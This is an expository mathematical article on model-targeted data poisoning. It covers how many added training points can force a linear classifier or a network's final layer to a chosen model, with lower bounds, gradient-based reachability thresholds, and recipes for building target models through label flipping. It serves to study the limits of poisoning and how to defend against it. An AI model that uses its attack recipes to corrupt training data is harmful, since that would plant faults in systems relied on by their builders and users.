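# How many poisoned training points it takes to produce a chosen classifier, and when that number must be set in advance

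## What it means to produce a chosen model by adding data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds examples chosen to make the trained model misbehave in a way the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an early example in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In 2008, researchers trained spam filters on "spam" full of words from ordinary mail, and the filters then blocked more legitimate messages.

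Most poisoning attackers want an effect, such as more errors. A stricter kind of attacker wants training to produce one particular model, with every parameter as specified, and tries to achieve this only by adding examples. Because the original data still influence training, a handful of added examples may not be enough, however cleverly the attacker designs them. For simple classifiers, researchers can prove that certain numbers of added examples are too few.

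### Training as minimisation

The sharpest results concern linear classifiers. A linear classifier takes a list of numbers x, the features of an example (such as pixel brightnesses or word counts), and has one weight per feature in a parameter vector θ. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the products to get a score, θ·x. The sign of the score is the predicted label, +1 or −1. The margin is the score times the true label y, and it is positive when the prediction is right.

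A loss function turns the margin into a measure of misfit. Hinge loss is max(0, 1 − margin), so it is zero when the margin is at least 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1. Logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which decreases smoothly toward zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. Hinge loss yields the support vector machine (SVM) and logistic loss yields logistic regression, according to *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a documentation page for the software library scikit-learn.

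Training means finding the θ that minimises

(1/N) · Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) + C · R(θ)

where the sum runs over the N training examples, ℓ is the loss on one example, and R is a regularisation penalty, usually half the squared length of θ. The penalty discourages large weights, and C sets its strength. Both losses are convex, and with the squared penalty the whole objective has exactly one lowest point, so a given training set always yields the same model.

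Now suppose an attacker adds n points. Multiplying the new objective by N + n does not move its lowest point, and gives

Σ ℓ over clean points + Σ ℓ over added points + (N + n) · C · R(θ).

The attacker controls the middle term and, through n, the weight of the penalty, but cannot change the clean sum. The clean sum plus N shares of the penalty is smallest at the model that training would have returned without the added points. The added terms therefore have to outweigh the increase in that total at the chosen model.

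### The game and its assumptions

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, set out the attack as a game in four steps.

1. N examples come at random from the true data distribution and form the clean set.
2. The attacker, who knows the clean set, the training process and the space of possible models, settles on a target model that serves the attacker's purpose.
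3. The attacker constructs n poisoning points.
4. The model builder trains on the clean set and the poisoning points together and obtains the induced model.

The attacker wants the induced model to be close to the target. The poisoning ratio is the number of poisoning points, n, divided by the number of clean points, N. It can exceed 1, and at 1 the poisoning points make up half of the mixed data.

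Suya and colleagues concede that full knowledge may be unrealistic in many settings. NIST calls attacks that assume it white-box, and says they are usually studied to test a system against the worst case. Lower limits on n proved under this assumption also hold for attackers who know less, since knowing less never makes a smaller set of points sufficient. The attacker may also give a poisoning point any features the input space allows and any label, even an absurd one.

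The attacker cannot alter or delete clean points, which usually requires administrative access to the system. This restriction matters more than the others because a limit proved for an attacker who can only add points does not apply to one who can also delete them.

Much of the literature studies attackers with less freedom than the game allows. A clean-label attacker controls the features of the added examples but not their labels. In NIST's example of malware detection, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods decide its label. A label-flipping attacker can change only labels. If either kind of attacker works by adding points, it has a smaller set of points to choose from, so it needs at least as many as an unrestricted attacker, and perhaps many more.

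*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies an attacker who does not fit this ordering. The attacker flips labels in the clean set without adding points, and knows the victim's family of models but not the loss function, training procedure or weights. This attacker knows less, but flipping a label removes a correct example as well as inserting a wrong one, which an attacker who can only add points cannot do. The number of flipped labels is therefore not interchangeable with the number of added points.

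### Picking a target

Most poisoning research studies objective-driven attacks, in which the attacker chooses an objective and searches for the points that maximise it. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, for instance, define an optimal attack as the one that gives the induced model the highest error at a given poisoning budget, meaning the number of points the attacker may add. In a model-targeted attack, the attacker first finds a model with the desired fault and then looks for points that make training return it. This differs from a "targeted" poisoning attack in NIST's usage, which changes predictions on a few chosen samples and need not involve a target model.

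Choosing the target parameters before looking for poisoning points makes the search easier. In an objective-driven attack, the points affect the test error only through the trained parameters, so the attacker must recompute how the trained model would change each time they adjust a point. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, observe that the problem becomes much simpler once the attacker knows which parameters to aim for, which they call "decoy parameters". The target is then fixed, and the attacker only has to find points that make it the minimiser. The same method works for any objective, whether the attacker wants errors everywhere or only on one group of people.

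To make a target model, Koh and colleagues take labelled examples on which the clean model has a high loss, flip their labels, add several copies of each to the clean set and train again. The flipped examples raise the error. Because the clean model fitted them badly under their true labels, it tends to fit them better once flipped, so learning them should not reduce accuracy on the clean data by much. By varying the loss cut-off and the number of copies, Koh and colleagues produced 99 candidates for a spam data set. They then dropped every candidate for which another had both higher test error and lower training loss, which left 48.

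Training on the clean set plus the flipped copies reproduces a target of this kind exactly, so the number of copies is one sufficient n, though a smaller n may also work. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, Suya and colleagues took a target that label flipping had produced with 6,510 points and reached a similar error rate, about 5 per cent, with 1,737.

A target can also be made without data, by editing a trained model's parameters directly. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) uses an attack that does this within a bound on the parameters' relative change. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes the aim as finding parameters that have low test accuracy but are close to the clean ones. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 92.35 to 21.48 per cent when the relative change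 could be as large as 1. But the procedure does not check whether training with a permitted number of added points, or on any data at all, would produce the same parameters.

Two target models with the same fault can also require very different numbers of poisoning points. Suya and colleagues compared two models that each misclassified about 11 per cent of the 1s and 7s. The model from the original recipe had a total loss of 4,941 on the clean set. A refined recipe, which repeats the search for high-loss examples as the model changes, reduced that to 3,233. Their attack needed 5,810 poisoning points to get close to the original model and 2,432 to get equally close to the refined one. The minimum for one specific model therefore does not establish the minimum for producing its fault. Lu and colleagues deal with this by defining the goal as a set of target models that all have the required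 error, and counting the attack as successful if it can reach any of them.

### Attainable models and near misses

Some models cannot result from training on any dataset. Suya and colleagues call a model attainable if training would return it on at least one possible training set, and the regularisation penalty alone rules many models out. Under hinge loss, the model with all weights zero has a loss of 1 on every example and no penalty, so its objective value is 1 whatever the data. Training returns a model whose objective value is no higher, so that model's penalty, C · R(θ), cannot exceed 1. With C = 0.01 and the usual squared penalty, R(θ) = ½‖θ‖², no training set yields a weight vector longer than about 14.1.

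Exact reproduction is a strict standard even for an attainable target, and an attacker may not need to meet it. Koh and colleagues found that missing an ambitious target sometimes did more damage than hitting a modest one exactly. "Exact" can also mean matching the target's parameters or only its decision boundary, which θ shares with every positive multiple of itself. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) distinguishes these two goals in studying how small a training set can teach a linear learner a given model when the teacher builds the set from scratch, with no clean data to outweigh.

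To measure a near miss, Suya and colleagues compare losses. The loss-based distance from a model θ₁ to a model θ₂ is

D(θ₁, θ₂) = max over all (x, y) of [ℓ(θ₁; x, y) − ℓ(θ₂; x, y)],

the largest amount by which θ₁ does worse than θ₂ on any possible example, in the data or not. If that amount is at most ε, θ₁ is ε-close to θ₂.

The distance between two models depends on their order. With hinge loss and a single feature between −1 and 1, a model with weight 0 has a loss of 1 everywhere, while a model with weight 2 has a loss that ranges from 0 to 3. The distance from the first model to the second is 1 − 0 = 1, and the distance back is 3 − 1 = 2. This distance is therefore not a metric in the mathematical sense, because a metric is the same in both directions. If features can grow without bound, the distance between two linear models is often infinite.

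With hinge loss, an induced model that is ε-close to the target, with ε below 1, makes the same prediction as the target wherever the target's score is at least 1 in size. The target's loss on its own prediction is zero there, so the induced model's loss on that prediction is below 1, which means it predicts the same label. Suya and colleagues stopped their SVM attacks at ε = 0.01 on income records, 0.1 on the digit images and 2.0 on Dogfish, a set of animal photographs. At 2.0 the guarantee no longer holds, so the two models may disagree even where the target's score is at least 1 in size.

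Closeness in loss also limits how far apart two models' weights can be. Suya and colleagues prove that if one model is ε-close to the other under hinge loss, and the absolute values of each model's weights sum to at most r, then the absolute differences between their weights sum to at most r·ε. The proof needs only one example, labeled −1, whose features are +1/r where the first model's weight is larger and −1/r elsewhere. Both models' scores on it lie between −1 and 1, where hinge loss is linear, so the gap in loss equals the sum of the absolute weight differences divided by r. That gap is at most ε, which gives the bound.

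This works only if the input space allows features of ±1/r, and pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot be negative. For such inputs, splitting the example into two, one for each label, and replacing the negative entries with zeros still gives a bound of 2r·ε when r is at least 1. Conversely, if features are bounded, a small difference in weights means a small difference in loss, so under hinge loss, closeness in weights and closeness in loss are equivalent up to a constant factor.

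The first question is how few poisoning points, n, can make training return the target model or one ε-close to it. Suya and colleagues prove a lower bound on n by comparing the target's loss with that of other models. They also give an algorithm that picks points one at a time, whereas Koh and colleagues fix the number of points when they define the problem. The second question is whether an attacker must know n before choosing the first point.

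## A lower bound from comparing losses

Suya and colleagues derive a lower bound on n from the fact that when training returns the target model, no other model has a lower objective on the mixed data. On the clean data alone, some other model almost always has a lower objective than the target, because the attacker chose the target for its faults. The poisoning points have to make up this difference, and each can contribute only a limited amount. The attacker therefore needs at least as many points as the difference divided by the most that one point can contribute.

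Ma, Zhu and Hsu had published a lower bound in 2019, but as Suya and colleagues point out, it applies only to models trained with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can influence the trained model, and usually makes the model less accurate.

### The theorem and its proof

Let θₚ be the target model and θ a comparison model, which can be any other model. L(θ) is the total loss of θ on the N clean points, without the penalty. D(θ, θₚ) is the loss-based distance from θ to θₚ, the largest amount by which θ does worse than the target on any possible example. By Theorem 2 of the paper, an attacker who wants training to return exactly θₚ needs at least

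z(θ) = [L(θₚ) − L(θ) + N · C · (R(θₚ) − R(θ))] / [D(θ, θₚ) + C · (R(θ) − R(θₚ))]

poisoning points. This holds for every θ, so n must be at least the largest value of z(θ) over all comparison models. (Strictly, it must be at least the supremum, since there may be no single model at which z is largest.)

The penalty terms make the formula look more complicated than it is. Adding C · R(θ) once to the average loss is the same as adding it to the loss on every example and then averaging. So define the penalised loss on one example as

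f(θ; x, y) = ℓ(θ; x, y) + C · R(θ).

The numerator of z(θ) is then the sum of f(θₚ) − f(θ) over the clean points. We call this the excess, E(θ), because it measures how much worse the target does than θ on the clean data. The denominator is the largest value that f(θ) − f(θₚ) can take on any possible example. We call this the offset, G(θ), because it is the most that one poisoning point can reduce the excess. In these terms the theorem is n ≥ E(θ) / G(θ), and the proof takes five steps.

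1. Suppose that n poisoning points make training return θₚ. Then the sum of f(θₚ) over all N + n points is no larger than the sum of f(θ) over the same points.
2. Move the clean terms to one side and the poisoning terms to the other. The excess E(θ) is then at most the sum of f(θ) − f(θₚ) over the poisoning points.
3. No term in that sum is larger than G(θ), so E(θ) ≤ n · G(θ).
4. Divide by G(θ), provided it is positive, to get n ≥ E(θ) / G(θ).
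5. The choice of θ was arbitrary, so the inequality holds for every comparison model, including whichever one gives the largest value.

Suya and colleagues argue by contradiction. They assume a poisoning set with fewer than z(θ) points and show that θ would then have a lower objective than the target on the mixed data. This gives the same inequality. Since n is a whole number, the bound can be rounded up.

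Step 4 requires the offset G(θ) to be positive, which it is whenever the target is attainable. If G(θ) were negative, the comparison model θ would have a lower penalised loss than the target on every possible example. It would then have a lower objective on every training set, so no data could produce the target. If G(θ) were zero, the target could at best tie with θ. In the published version of the theorem, a model is attainable only if it is the unique minimiser for some training set, which excludes ties.

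When G(θ) is negative, θ does better by at least |G(θ)| on each of the N clean points, so the excess is at least N|G(θ)| and the ratio z(θ) is −N or lower. A program that keeps only the highest ratio would discard this value, even though it proves that no number of poisoned points is enough.

### Which comparison models give a strong bound

The model trained on the clean data has the largest possible excess, since it minimises the clean sum of f, but it need not give the largest z(θ). Because it is so unlike the target, it may have a very high loss on some example that the target fits well, and one poisoning point at that example would cancel a large part of the excess. A model between the clean model and the target has a smaller excess but also a smaller offset, so its ratio can be higher.

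The model with all weights zero, for example, is a weak choice. Under hinge loss its objective is 1 on any data, so its excess is L(θₚ) + N · C · R(θₚ) − N. That is positive only if the target's objective on the clean data is above 1, and few useful targets do worse than a model that scores every example zero.

For linear classifiers, the bound can be positive even when features can grow without limit. This contradicts a remark by Suya and colleagues, in the published version, that the bound is 0 when the loss difference is unbounded, as it often is with such features. They take this to mean that the attacker is very powerful and may need only a few points, possibly one. An infinite loss difference does make z(θ) useless for that particular θ, but shrunken copies of the target keep the difference finite. If θ = c · θₚ with c between 0 and 1, the copy's hinge loss exceeds the target's by at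 most 1 − c, which happens on examples where the target's margin is exactly 1. At larger margins the copy's own loss is smaller, and on examples that the target misclassifies, the copy has the lower loss. The loss difference therefore stays finite however large the features become, and z(θ) can be well above zero if the target misclassifies much of the clean data. The closed form that Lu and colleagues derive for linear models from gradients also stays positive for many targets when features are unbounded.

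### What the proof assumes about training

None of the five steps uses convexity. The loss can have any shape and the models can come from any family, as long as training returns a model with the lowest objective in the whole family. The research group's summary gives the lower bound for any loss function, but the guarantee that their attack converges on the target requires a loss that is strongly convex and cannot change arbitrarily fast.

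If the loss is convex and continuous, the target is attainable and the possible examples form a closed and bounded set, the best bound over all comparison models would be exact for an attacker who could add fractions of points. To see why, suppose n is at least z(θ) for every θ. Then for each comparison model there is some example that would cancel the excess if the attacker added it n times. Different comparison models may call for different examples, but the attacker has to deal with all of them using one poisoning set. For convex losses, a standard minimax theorem guarantees a single mixture of examples, with total weight n, that cancels the excess against every comparison model at once, so that training returns the target. The weights in this mixture may be fractions, whereas a real attacker adds whole points, so the true minimum can be higher than the bound. Without convexity the minimax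 step can fail, and the true minimum may be far above the bound.

With neural networks the problem is more basic, because training rarely satisfies step 1. Training usually follows the gradient downhill from random starting weights and stops when progress becomes slow, so the resulting model may have a higher objective than many others. Finding a comparison model with a lower objective on the mixed data therefore doesn't prove that training won't return the target.

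The bound can fail when the trained model depends on the starting weights. Suppose training on the clean data ends at model A from one set of starting weights and at model B from another, and A has the lower objective. If B is the target and A is the comparison model, the excess is positive. Whenever the offset is also positive, the formula implies that the attacker needs at least one poisoning point. But the attacker may need none, because training on the clean data already produces B from the right starting weights.

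The bound could survive a small, known error in training. If training always came within δ of the lowest objective, step 1 would hold with an allowance of δ for each of the N + n examples, and the result would be

n ≥ [E(θ) − N · δ] / [G(θ) + δ].

A solver can certify that δ is tiny for a convex model, but there is usually no way to certify any useful value for a large network.

Suya and colleagues attacked a three-layer network on the handwritten 1s and 7s by flipping labels at a poisoning ratio of 0.5. Accuracy on the attacked digit varied widely between runs, even with the same starting weights and the same batch size (the number of examples per training step). It also varied when only the starting weights changed. For a workable comparison, they trained on the whole data set at every step and used the target's starting weights throughout. The same data then lead to the same model, but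 that model can still be a poor minimum, so the lower bound still does not apply.

Some methods do not assume a global minimum. Lu and colleagues require only that the gradient of the training objective be zero at the target, which is also true of many models that are not global minima. Sosnin, in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, analyzes the training procedure itself. The method computes a set containing every parameter update that a permitted amount of tampering could cause, and uses it to bound the models that training could reach. That amount of tampering cannot produce a target outside the final set, but a target inside may also be unreachable because the method deliberately overestimates the set.

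### Computing the bound

Any single comparison model gives a valid lower bound, so there is no need to evaluate z(θ) for every possible model, which would be impossible. A poor search for a comparison model only makes the bound weaker.

Suya and colleagues get their comparison models from their own attack. The attack adds one point at a time, retrains, and searches for the example on which the current model's loss exceeds the target's by the most. That largest difference is D(θ, θₚ), the part of the denominator that is hard to compute, with the current model as θ. The remaining terms need only the clean losses and penalties of two known models, so the attack can also calculate z(θ) after every added point with almost no extra computation. At the end it reports the highest value found.

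On the digit images and on Dogfish, the computed value peaked partway through the attack and then declined. Suya and colleagues suggest that the bound may therefore be very tight, since running the attack for longer would not raise it. This is weak evidence, because the attack visits only one sequence of models, and other models could give a higher value. They are more cautious in their conference slides, which list two possible reasons for the gap between the bound and the number of points used. The empirical bound may be loose, or the attack may be inefficient.

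The denominator must be at least the true maximum loss difference. An overestimate makes z(θ) smaller but leaves the bound valid. For example, 53 of the 57 features in the income records are binary, and letting them take any value between 0 and 1 might give a larger maximum than any real record allows. An underestimate makes z(θ) too large, so z(θ) may exceed a number of poisoned points that actually works.

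For hinge loss, the maximum difference between the two models' losses can be computed exactly. For each label, the input space divides into up to four regions, according to whether each model's loss is zero or positive, and within each region the difference is a linear function of the features. The difference can be positive only where the comparison model's loss is positive, which leaves two linear functions to maximise for each label. When the features have simple limits, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, standard solvers find the global maximum of each.

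The difference between two logistic losses is not concave, so a search that climbs from a starting point can get stuck at a local maximum. Suya and colleagues ran Adam, a common gradient-based optimiser, from several random starting points, but the value it finds may still be well below the true maximum. They therefore report no lower bounds for logistic regression, and Lu and colleagues count this difficulty as a drawback of the method.

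The same inaccuracy harms the attack much less. Suya and colleagues note that the attack has similar convergence guarantees if the search always finds at least some fixed fraction of the true maximum. Dividing the search result by that fraction would also correct the lower bound, but the search does not provide the fraction.

A cruder denominator would make the bound valid for logistic regression without a local search. Logistic loss never changes by more than the margin does, so D(θ, θₚ) cannot exceed the largest possible absolute value of (θ − θₚ) · x. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, that maximum is either the sum of the positive entries of θ − θₚ or the sum of the absolute values of its negative entries, whichever is larger. The resulting bound is lower than the exact one, but it cannot rule out a number of points that works. The theorem therefore still applies to logistic regression,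 and the obstacle is the local search.

Another problem in the experiments is that the attack only gets close to its original target. Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the number of points needed to reproduce a target exactly, so comparing that bound with the number of points the attack used would mix two different goals. Suya and colleagues therefore run the attack until the induced model is close enough to the original target, then run it again with that induced model as the new target and compute the bound from the models produced during the second run. The points from the first run produce the new target exactly, so it is attainable, and the minimum number of points needed to reach it lies between the computed bound and the number used in the first run. They did the same for models that the attack of Koh and colleagues had induced.

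This procedure concerns only one near miss, the model that a particular attack produced. Another model equally close to the original target might need fewer poisoned points and would suit an attacker just as well.

### Models merely close to the target

To hold for every model θ′ that is ε-close to the target, a lower bound has to take the smallest requirement among those models, where the requirement for each θ′ is the largest z over all comparison models. Suya and colleagues find this min-max problem hard to solve, so in Corollary 1 they replace it with a simpler and weaker expression.

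The corollary needs an extra assumption, since loss-based distance depends on the order of the two models. If one model is ε-close to another, the second must be kε-close to the first, for some constant k. Under this assumption, and with R⁎ as an upper limit on the penalty function R, any attack that ends ε-close to the target needs at least

z′(θ) = [L(θₚ) − L(θ) − N · C · R⁎ − N · k · ε] / [D(θ, θₚ) + C · R⁎ + k · ε]

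points, again for every comparison model θ.

The formula comes from applying Theorem 2 to the induced model θ′ as an exact target, then replacing everything that depends on the unknown θ′ with its worst case. On each clean point, the loss of θ′ is at most kε below the target's, so its total clean loss is at least L(θₚ) − N · k · ε. The comparison model's largest disadvantage against θ′ exceeds its largest disadvantage against the target by at most kε. The penalty function lies between 0 and R⁎ for every model, so R(θ′) − R(θ) is at least −R⁎.

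The final lines of the paper's appendix mistakenly have a minus sign before kε in the denominator. The sign should be a plus, as it is in the inequality just above them and in the statement of the corollary. A minus sign would make the denominator too small and the bound too high, so the formula could rule out attacks that succeed.

The corollary is valid but often empty, mainly because of R⁎. For an SVM, Suya and colleagues take R⁎ from the general cap of 1 on C · R(θ). If nothing better is available, N · C · R⁎ equals N, and the numerator becomes

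L(θₚ) − L(θ) − N − N · k · ε.

This is positive only if the target's average clean loss exceeds the comparison model's by more than 1. The target would then fit the clean data worse than the all-zero model, which gives every input the same score.

The targets in the digit experiments fall far short of this. The clean set has 13,007 images, and the six SVM targets that Suya and colleagues made with their two recipes have total clean losses between 1,767 and 5,428. Even with a hypothetical comparison model that has zero loss, the numerator for the worst-fitting target would be about −7,600 before the deduction for ε, so the corollary gives only a negative lower bound on n.

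The term in kε can lower the bound just as much. Under hinge loss, Suya and colleagues obtain k = r · q, where r is the limit on the sum of the absolute weights and q is the limit on the size of the features. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the extra factor of 2 for non-negative features gives k = 2r. If the absolute weights can add up to 5, then k is 10, and at ε = 0.1 the term N · k · ε subtracts another N from the numerator.

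The corollary also does not reduce to Theorem 2 when ε is zero. Under hinge loss over these pixel values, zero distance means that the induced model is the target, so the two bounds should match, but the corollary still subtracts N · C · R⁎. This happens because the derivation allows the induced model's penalty to be anything from 0 to R⁎, even though a model with nearly the same weights as the target must have nearly the same penalty.

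Suya and colleagues mention this as a way to improve the result, without carrying it out. For hinge loss the calculation is short. If the absolute differences between the two models' weights add up to at most r · ε, then with the usual squared penalty R(θ′) and R(θₚ) differ by at most r² · ε. Keep the target's penalty in the formula, allow for that small difference, and write s = (k + C · r²) · ε. The bound becomes

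n ≥ [E(θ) − N · s] / [G(θ) + s],

with the same excess and offset as in Theorem 2. As ε shrinks to zero, so does s, and the bound approaches the exact one.

Whether the improved bound is informative still depends on ε. On pixel data the extra factor of 2 applies to the penalty term too, so s is (2r + 2C · r²) · ε. With r = 5 and C = 0.01, s is 1.05 at ε = 0.1, the closeness that Suya and colleagues used for the digit images, and the deduction is still slightly more than N. At ε = 0.01 the deduction falls to about a tenth of N, or 1,366 for the digit images. If the comparison model fits the clean data well, some of the targets have an excess several times larger than that, so the bound would be positive for them.

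## A threshold from cancelling gradients

Lu and colleagues derive a lower bound from the gradient of the training objective at the target, so they need no comparison model. For a linear classifier, this gives a threshold on the poisoning ratio that depends only on the target's margins on the clean data. If the attacker can give poisoning points any features, some set of them will produce the target if and only if the ratio is at or above this threshold.

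### Reachability

The gradient of the loss on one example is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the lowest point of a smooth objective the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, because otherwise a small change in the parameters would lower the objective further. Let g_c be the average gradient of the N clean points at the target θₚ, and g_p the average gradient of the n poisoning points there. Leaving the regularisation penalty aside for now, the condition is

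g_c + (n/N) · g_p = 0.

The clean gradient is rarely zero at the target, since training on the clean data alone would lead to a different classifier. The poisoning points have to cancel that gradient. Lu and colleagues call a target reachable at a given poisoning ratio if some poisoning data can do this.

A zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum, so training may never return a reachable model. Lu and colleagues accept this to cover non-convex losses. For linear classifiers with a convex loss, however, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

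Their first theorem describes what happens as the poisoning ratio grows. Let p = n/(N + n) be the poisoning points' share of the mixed data, and let 𝒢 be the set of average gradients that the permitted poisoning data can have at the target. The average gradient of the mixed data is (1 − p) · g_c + p · g for some g in 𝒢. The target is reachable at share p exactly when some g in 𝒢 makes this average zero.

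So far this only restates the definition, but the sets of mixtures have a useful shape. Each is convex, and each contains the sets for all smaller shares. An attacker with more poisoning points than necessary can use the surplus to imitate the clean data, which leaves the composition of the mixed data unchanged. A target that is reachable at one ratio is therefore reachable at every higher ratio, and each target has a single threshold. (The argument lets poisoning points have fractional weights. With whole points the imitation may be slightly off.)

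The set contains only the clean gradient at p = 0 and is the whole of 𝒢 at p = 1, where the clean data have no effect. If 𝒢 does not contain zero even when the attacker may use any example, no training set makes the target stationary, so no poisoning budget is large enough.

### One number for linear models

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so checking whether the mixtures include zero could be hard. For linear classifiers, the second theorem reduces the check to a single number.

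The loss of a linear classifier depends on an example only through the margin m = y · (θ·x), so its gradient is ℓ′(m) · y · x, where ℓ′(m) is the slope of the loss at that margin. The inner product of this gradient with the target θₚ is m · ℓ′(m). Let A be the average of m · ℓ′(m) over the clean points, which equals θₚ · g_c.

Taking the inner product of the cancellation condition with θₚ gives

A + (n/N) · (average of m · ℓ′(m) over the poisoning points) = 0.

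If m · ℓ′(m) is never below −K, its average over the poisoning points isn't either, so n/N must be at least A/K. This bound still holds when the attacker is limited to certain features, because a restriction only removes options.

The inner product gives only one of the equations that the attacker has to satisfy. If features are unrestricted, the attacker can satisfy the others by placing every poisoning point on the line through the origin in the direction of g_c. The gradient of each poisoning point is then a multiple of g_c, and the equation above fixes the total length of these gradients. As long as A is not zero, the attacker can give a poisoning point any margin under the target by moving it along the line. The points can be identical copies of one example, so the attacker needs no fractional weights. When A is positive, the smallest sufficient n is N · A/K, rounded up.

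If A is negative, the poisoning points must instead supply a positive value of m · ℓ′(m). For the standard losses, this value has no upper limit because the attacker can choose points that the target misclassifies by any margin, so any positive ratio is enough. Any positive ratio is also enough when A is zero but g_c is not. Points on the line then have margin zero under the target, and the attacker can make their gradients as large as necessary by moving them further out.

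Many linear classifiers add a constant, called a bias term, to the score. The bias term is equivalent to a weight on an extra feature that equals 1 in every example. The attacker cannot change that feature, so a bias term restricts the features. For such models, the condition n/N ≥ A/K remains necessary but may no longer be sufficient.

### The logistic constant

Logistic loss has slope −1/(1 + e^m), so m · ℓ′(m) = −m/(1 + e^m). To find K, maximise m/(1 + e^m). Setting the derivative to zero gives

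(m − 1) · e^m = 1,

which has the solution m ≈ 1.2785. At that margin 1 + e^m equals m/(m − 1), so the maximum itself is m − 1, about 0.2785. Its exact value is W(1/e), where Lambert's function W(a) is the number w for which w · e^w = a.

Lu and colleagues define the reachability threshold for logistic regression as

τ = max(0, θₚ · g_c / 0.2785),

and the target is reachable only if n/N ≥ τ.

The most effective poisoning point is therefore one that the target classifies correctly with a margin of about 1.28. The loss is too flat at larger margins for the point to have much influence, and although the slope is steeper at smaller positive margins, the product of margin and slope is lower.

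Multiplying by N turns the threshold into a count. The attacker needs at least

Σ [−mᵢ/(1 + e^(mᵢ))] / 0.2785

poisoning points, where the sum runs over the clean points and mᵢ is the target's margin on each. A clean point that the target misclassifies with margin −5 adds about 17.8 to this number. One that the target classifies correctly with margin 5 lowers it by only about 0.12, and no clean point can lower it by more than 1. The calculation requires no training, only the target's margins on the clean set.

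Lu and colleagues give an example with three clean points, one feature and a bias. The points at −1 and 1 have the label +1, and the point at 0 has the label −1. Logistic regression converts a score s into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the label is +1. Training on these points gives a weight of 0 and a bias of ln 2, so the model assigns every input a probability of 2/3, the share of positive labels.

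Suppose the attacker wants a weight of 0 and a bias of 2 ln 2, about 1.386, which raises the probability to 4/5. The target's margins are 1.386 on the two positive points and −1.386 on the negative one. These points contribute −0.277, −0.277 and 1.109 to the sum, for a total of 0.555. Dividing by 0.2785 gives 1.99, so one poisoning point is too few, whatever its features, and τ is 1.99/3, or about 0.66. (Lu and colleagues round their constants earlier and get 0.67.) Two points are enough, because adding two at 0 with the label +1 makes four of the five labels positive, and training then returns the target exactly.

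### Losses with other constants

Hinge loss has slope −1 at margins below 1 and slope 0 above. A poisoning point contributes at most 1, at a margin of exactly 1, so K is 1. The clean points' contributions also depend on the loss, so this value of K does not by itself make SVMs easier to poison than logistic regression.

Least-squares regression has no positive threshold, and a single poisoning point is enough. The model predicts a number θ·x, and the loss is half the squared difference from the true value y. The gradient is (θ·x − y) · x, and its inner product with θ can be as negative as the attacker likes because y has no limit. The attacker can choose a point whose features are the sum of the clean gradients at the target, N · g_c, and whose y is 1 more than the target predicts for those features. The gradient at this point is −N · g_c, which cancels the clean sum. A regularisation penalty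 only changes the vector that the point has to cancel.

Statisticians already knew that one bad point can move a least-squares fit arbitrarily far. Lu and colleagues add that the attacker can choose exactly where the fit ends up. However, the fewer points the attacker uses, the more extreme those points have to be. When Lu and colleagues poisoned a regression on two-dimensional data, the poisoned points lay further from the clean data at smaller poisoning ratios.

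The paper also constructs a loss for which poisoning is nearly powerless. The loss is zero at every positive margin, and its slope flattens to zero as the margin rises to zero, so m · ℓ′(m) is never negative and K is 0. If the target misclassifies even one clean point, A is positive and no amount of added data can offset it. But nobody would train with this loss, because the model with all weights zero has zero loss on every dataset. Any loss that slopes downward at margin zero has a positive K.

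### More classes and neural networks

A linear classifier for c classes has one weight vector per class, and these vectors form a matrix Θ. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class. Logistic loss is the two-class version.

The gradients are now matrices as well. Lu and colleagues again take the inner product with the target, multiplying matching entries and adding them up. They prove that no example can contribute less than −W((c − 1)/e), so the poisoning ratio must be at least

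τ(c) = max(0, ⟨Θₚ, G_c⟩ / W((c − 1)/e)),

where G_c is the average clean gradient at the target Θₚ. An example contributes the most when the score of its true class exceeds the score of every other class by the same amount. With two classes the constant is 0.2785 as before. It rises to about 1.10 with 10 classes and 3.15 with 200, since one example can influence more rival classes at once.

This condition is necessary but may not be sufficient when c is above 2. Cancelling one inner product does not cancel a whole matrix.

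Lu and colleagues report higher thresholds in their experiments than they prove. They use the two-class constant throughout because they find it "much more indicative" than the conservative τ(c). This multiplies the threshold by about 4 for 10 classes and about 11 for 200. For one target model on the ten handwritten digits, they report a threshold of 1.15 for logistic regression, but the proved threshold is about 0.29, so the theorem does not rule out success at ratios between the two.

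For a neural network the same formula applies to the final layer, which is a linear classifier whose inputs are the features that the earlier layers compute. If training ends at a point where the whole gradient is zero, the final layer's gradient is zero too, so the threshold is still necessary. There are several reasons why it may not be sufficient:

- The poisoning points must also cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers, which the formula ignores.
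- The attacker chooses images or other inputs, and the earlier layers may not turn any of them into the features that the final layer would require.
- Even if the whole gradient is zero at the target, training from different starting weights may end somewhere else.

The necessary condition also depends on training reaching a zero gradient. If training stops early, while the gradient is still far from zero, the network could end at parameters that the threshold excludes.

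Lu and colleagues give a second necessary condition for networks. Each poisoning point contributes a matrix of rank 1 to the final layer's gradient, so the number of distinct poisoning points must be at least the rank of the clean gradient matrix. This requirement is weak for cross-entropy loss because the entries of each example's gradient sum to zero across the classes, so the rank is at most c − 1 for c classes, or 9 for ten classes.

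*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the threshold to predict which test images an attacker could most easily get a network to misclassify. Xu and colleagues change a clean network's parameters with a single gradient step, just large enough that the network mislabels one image. They then compute τ for the changed parameters and call it a "poison budget lower bound", though they state that it is only a necessary condition. As with any single target, other parameters that mislabel the same image may require fewer points. They also study an attacker who replaces clean images, which changes the clean gradient in the formula, so τ is not a strict limit in that case.

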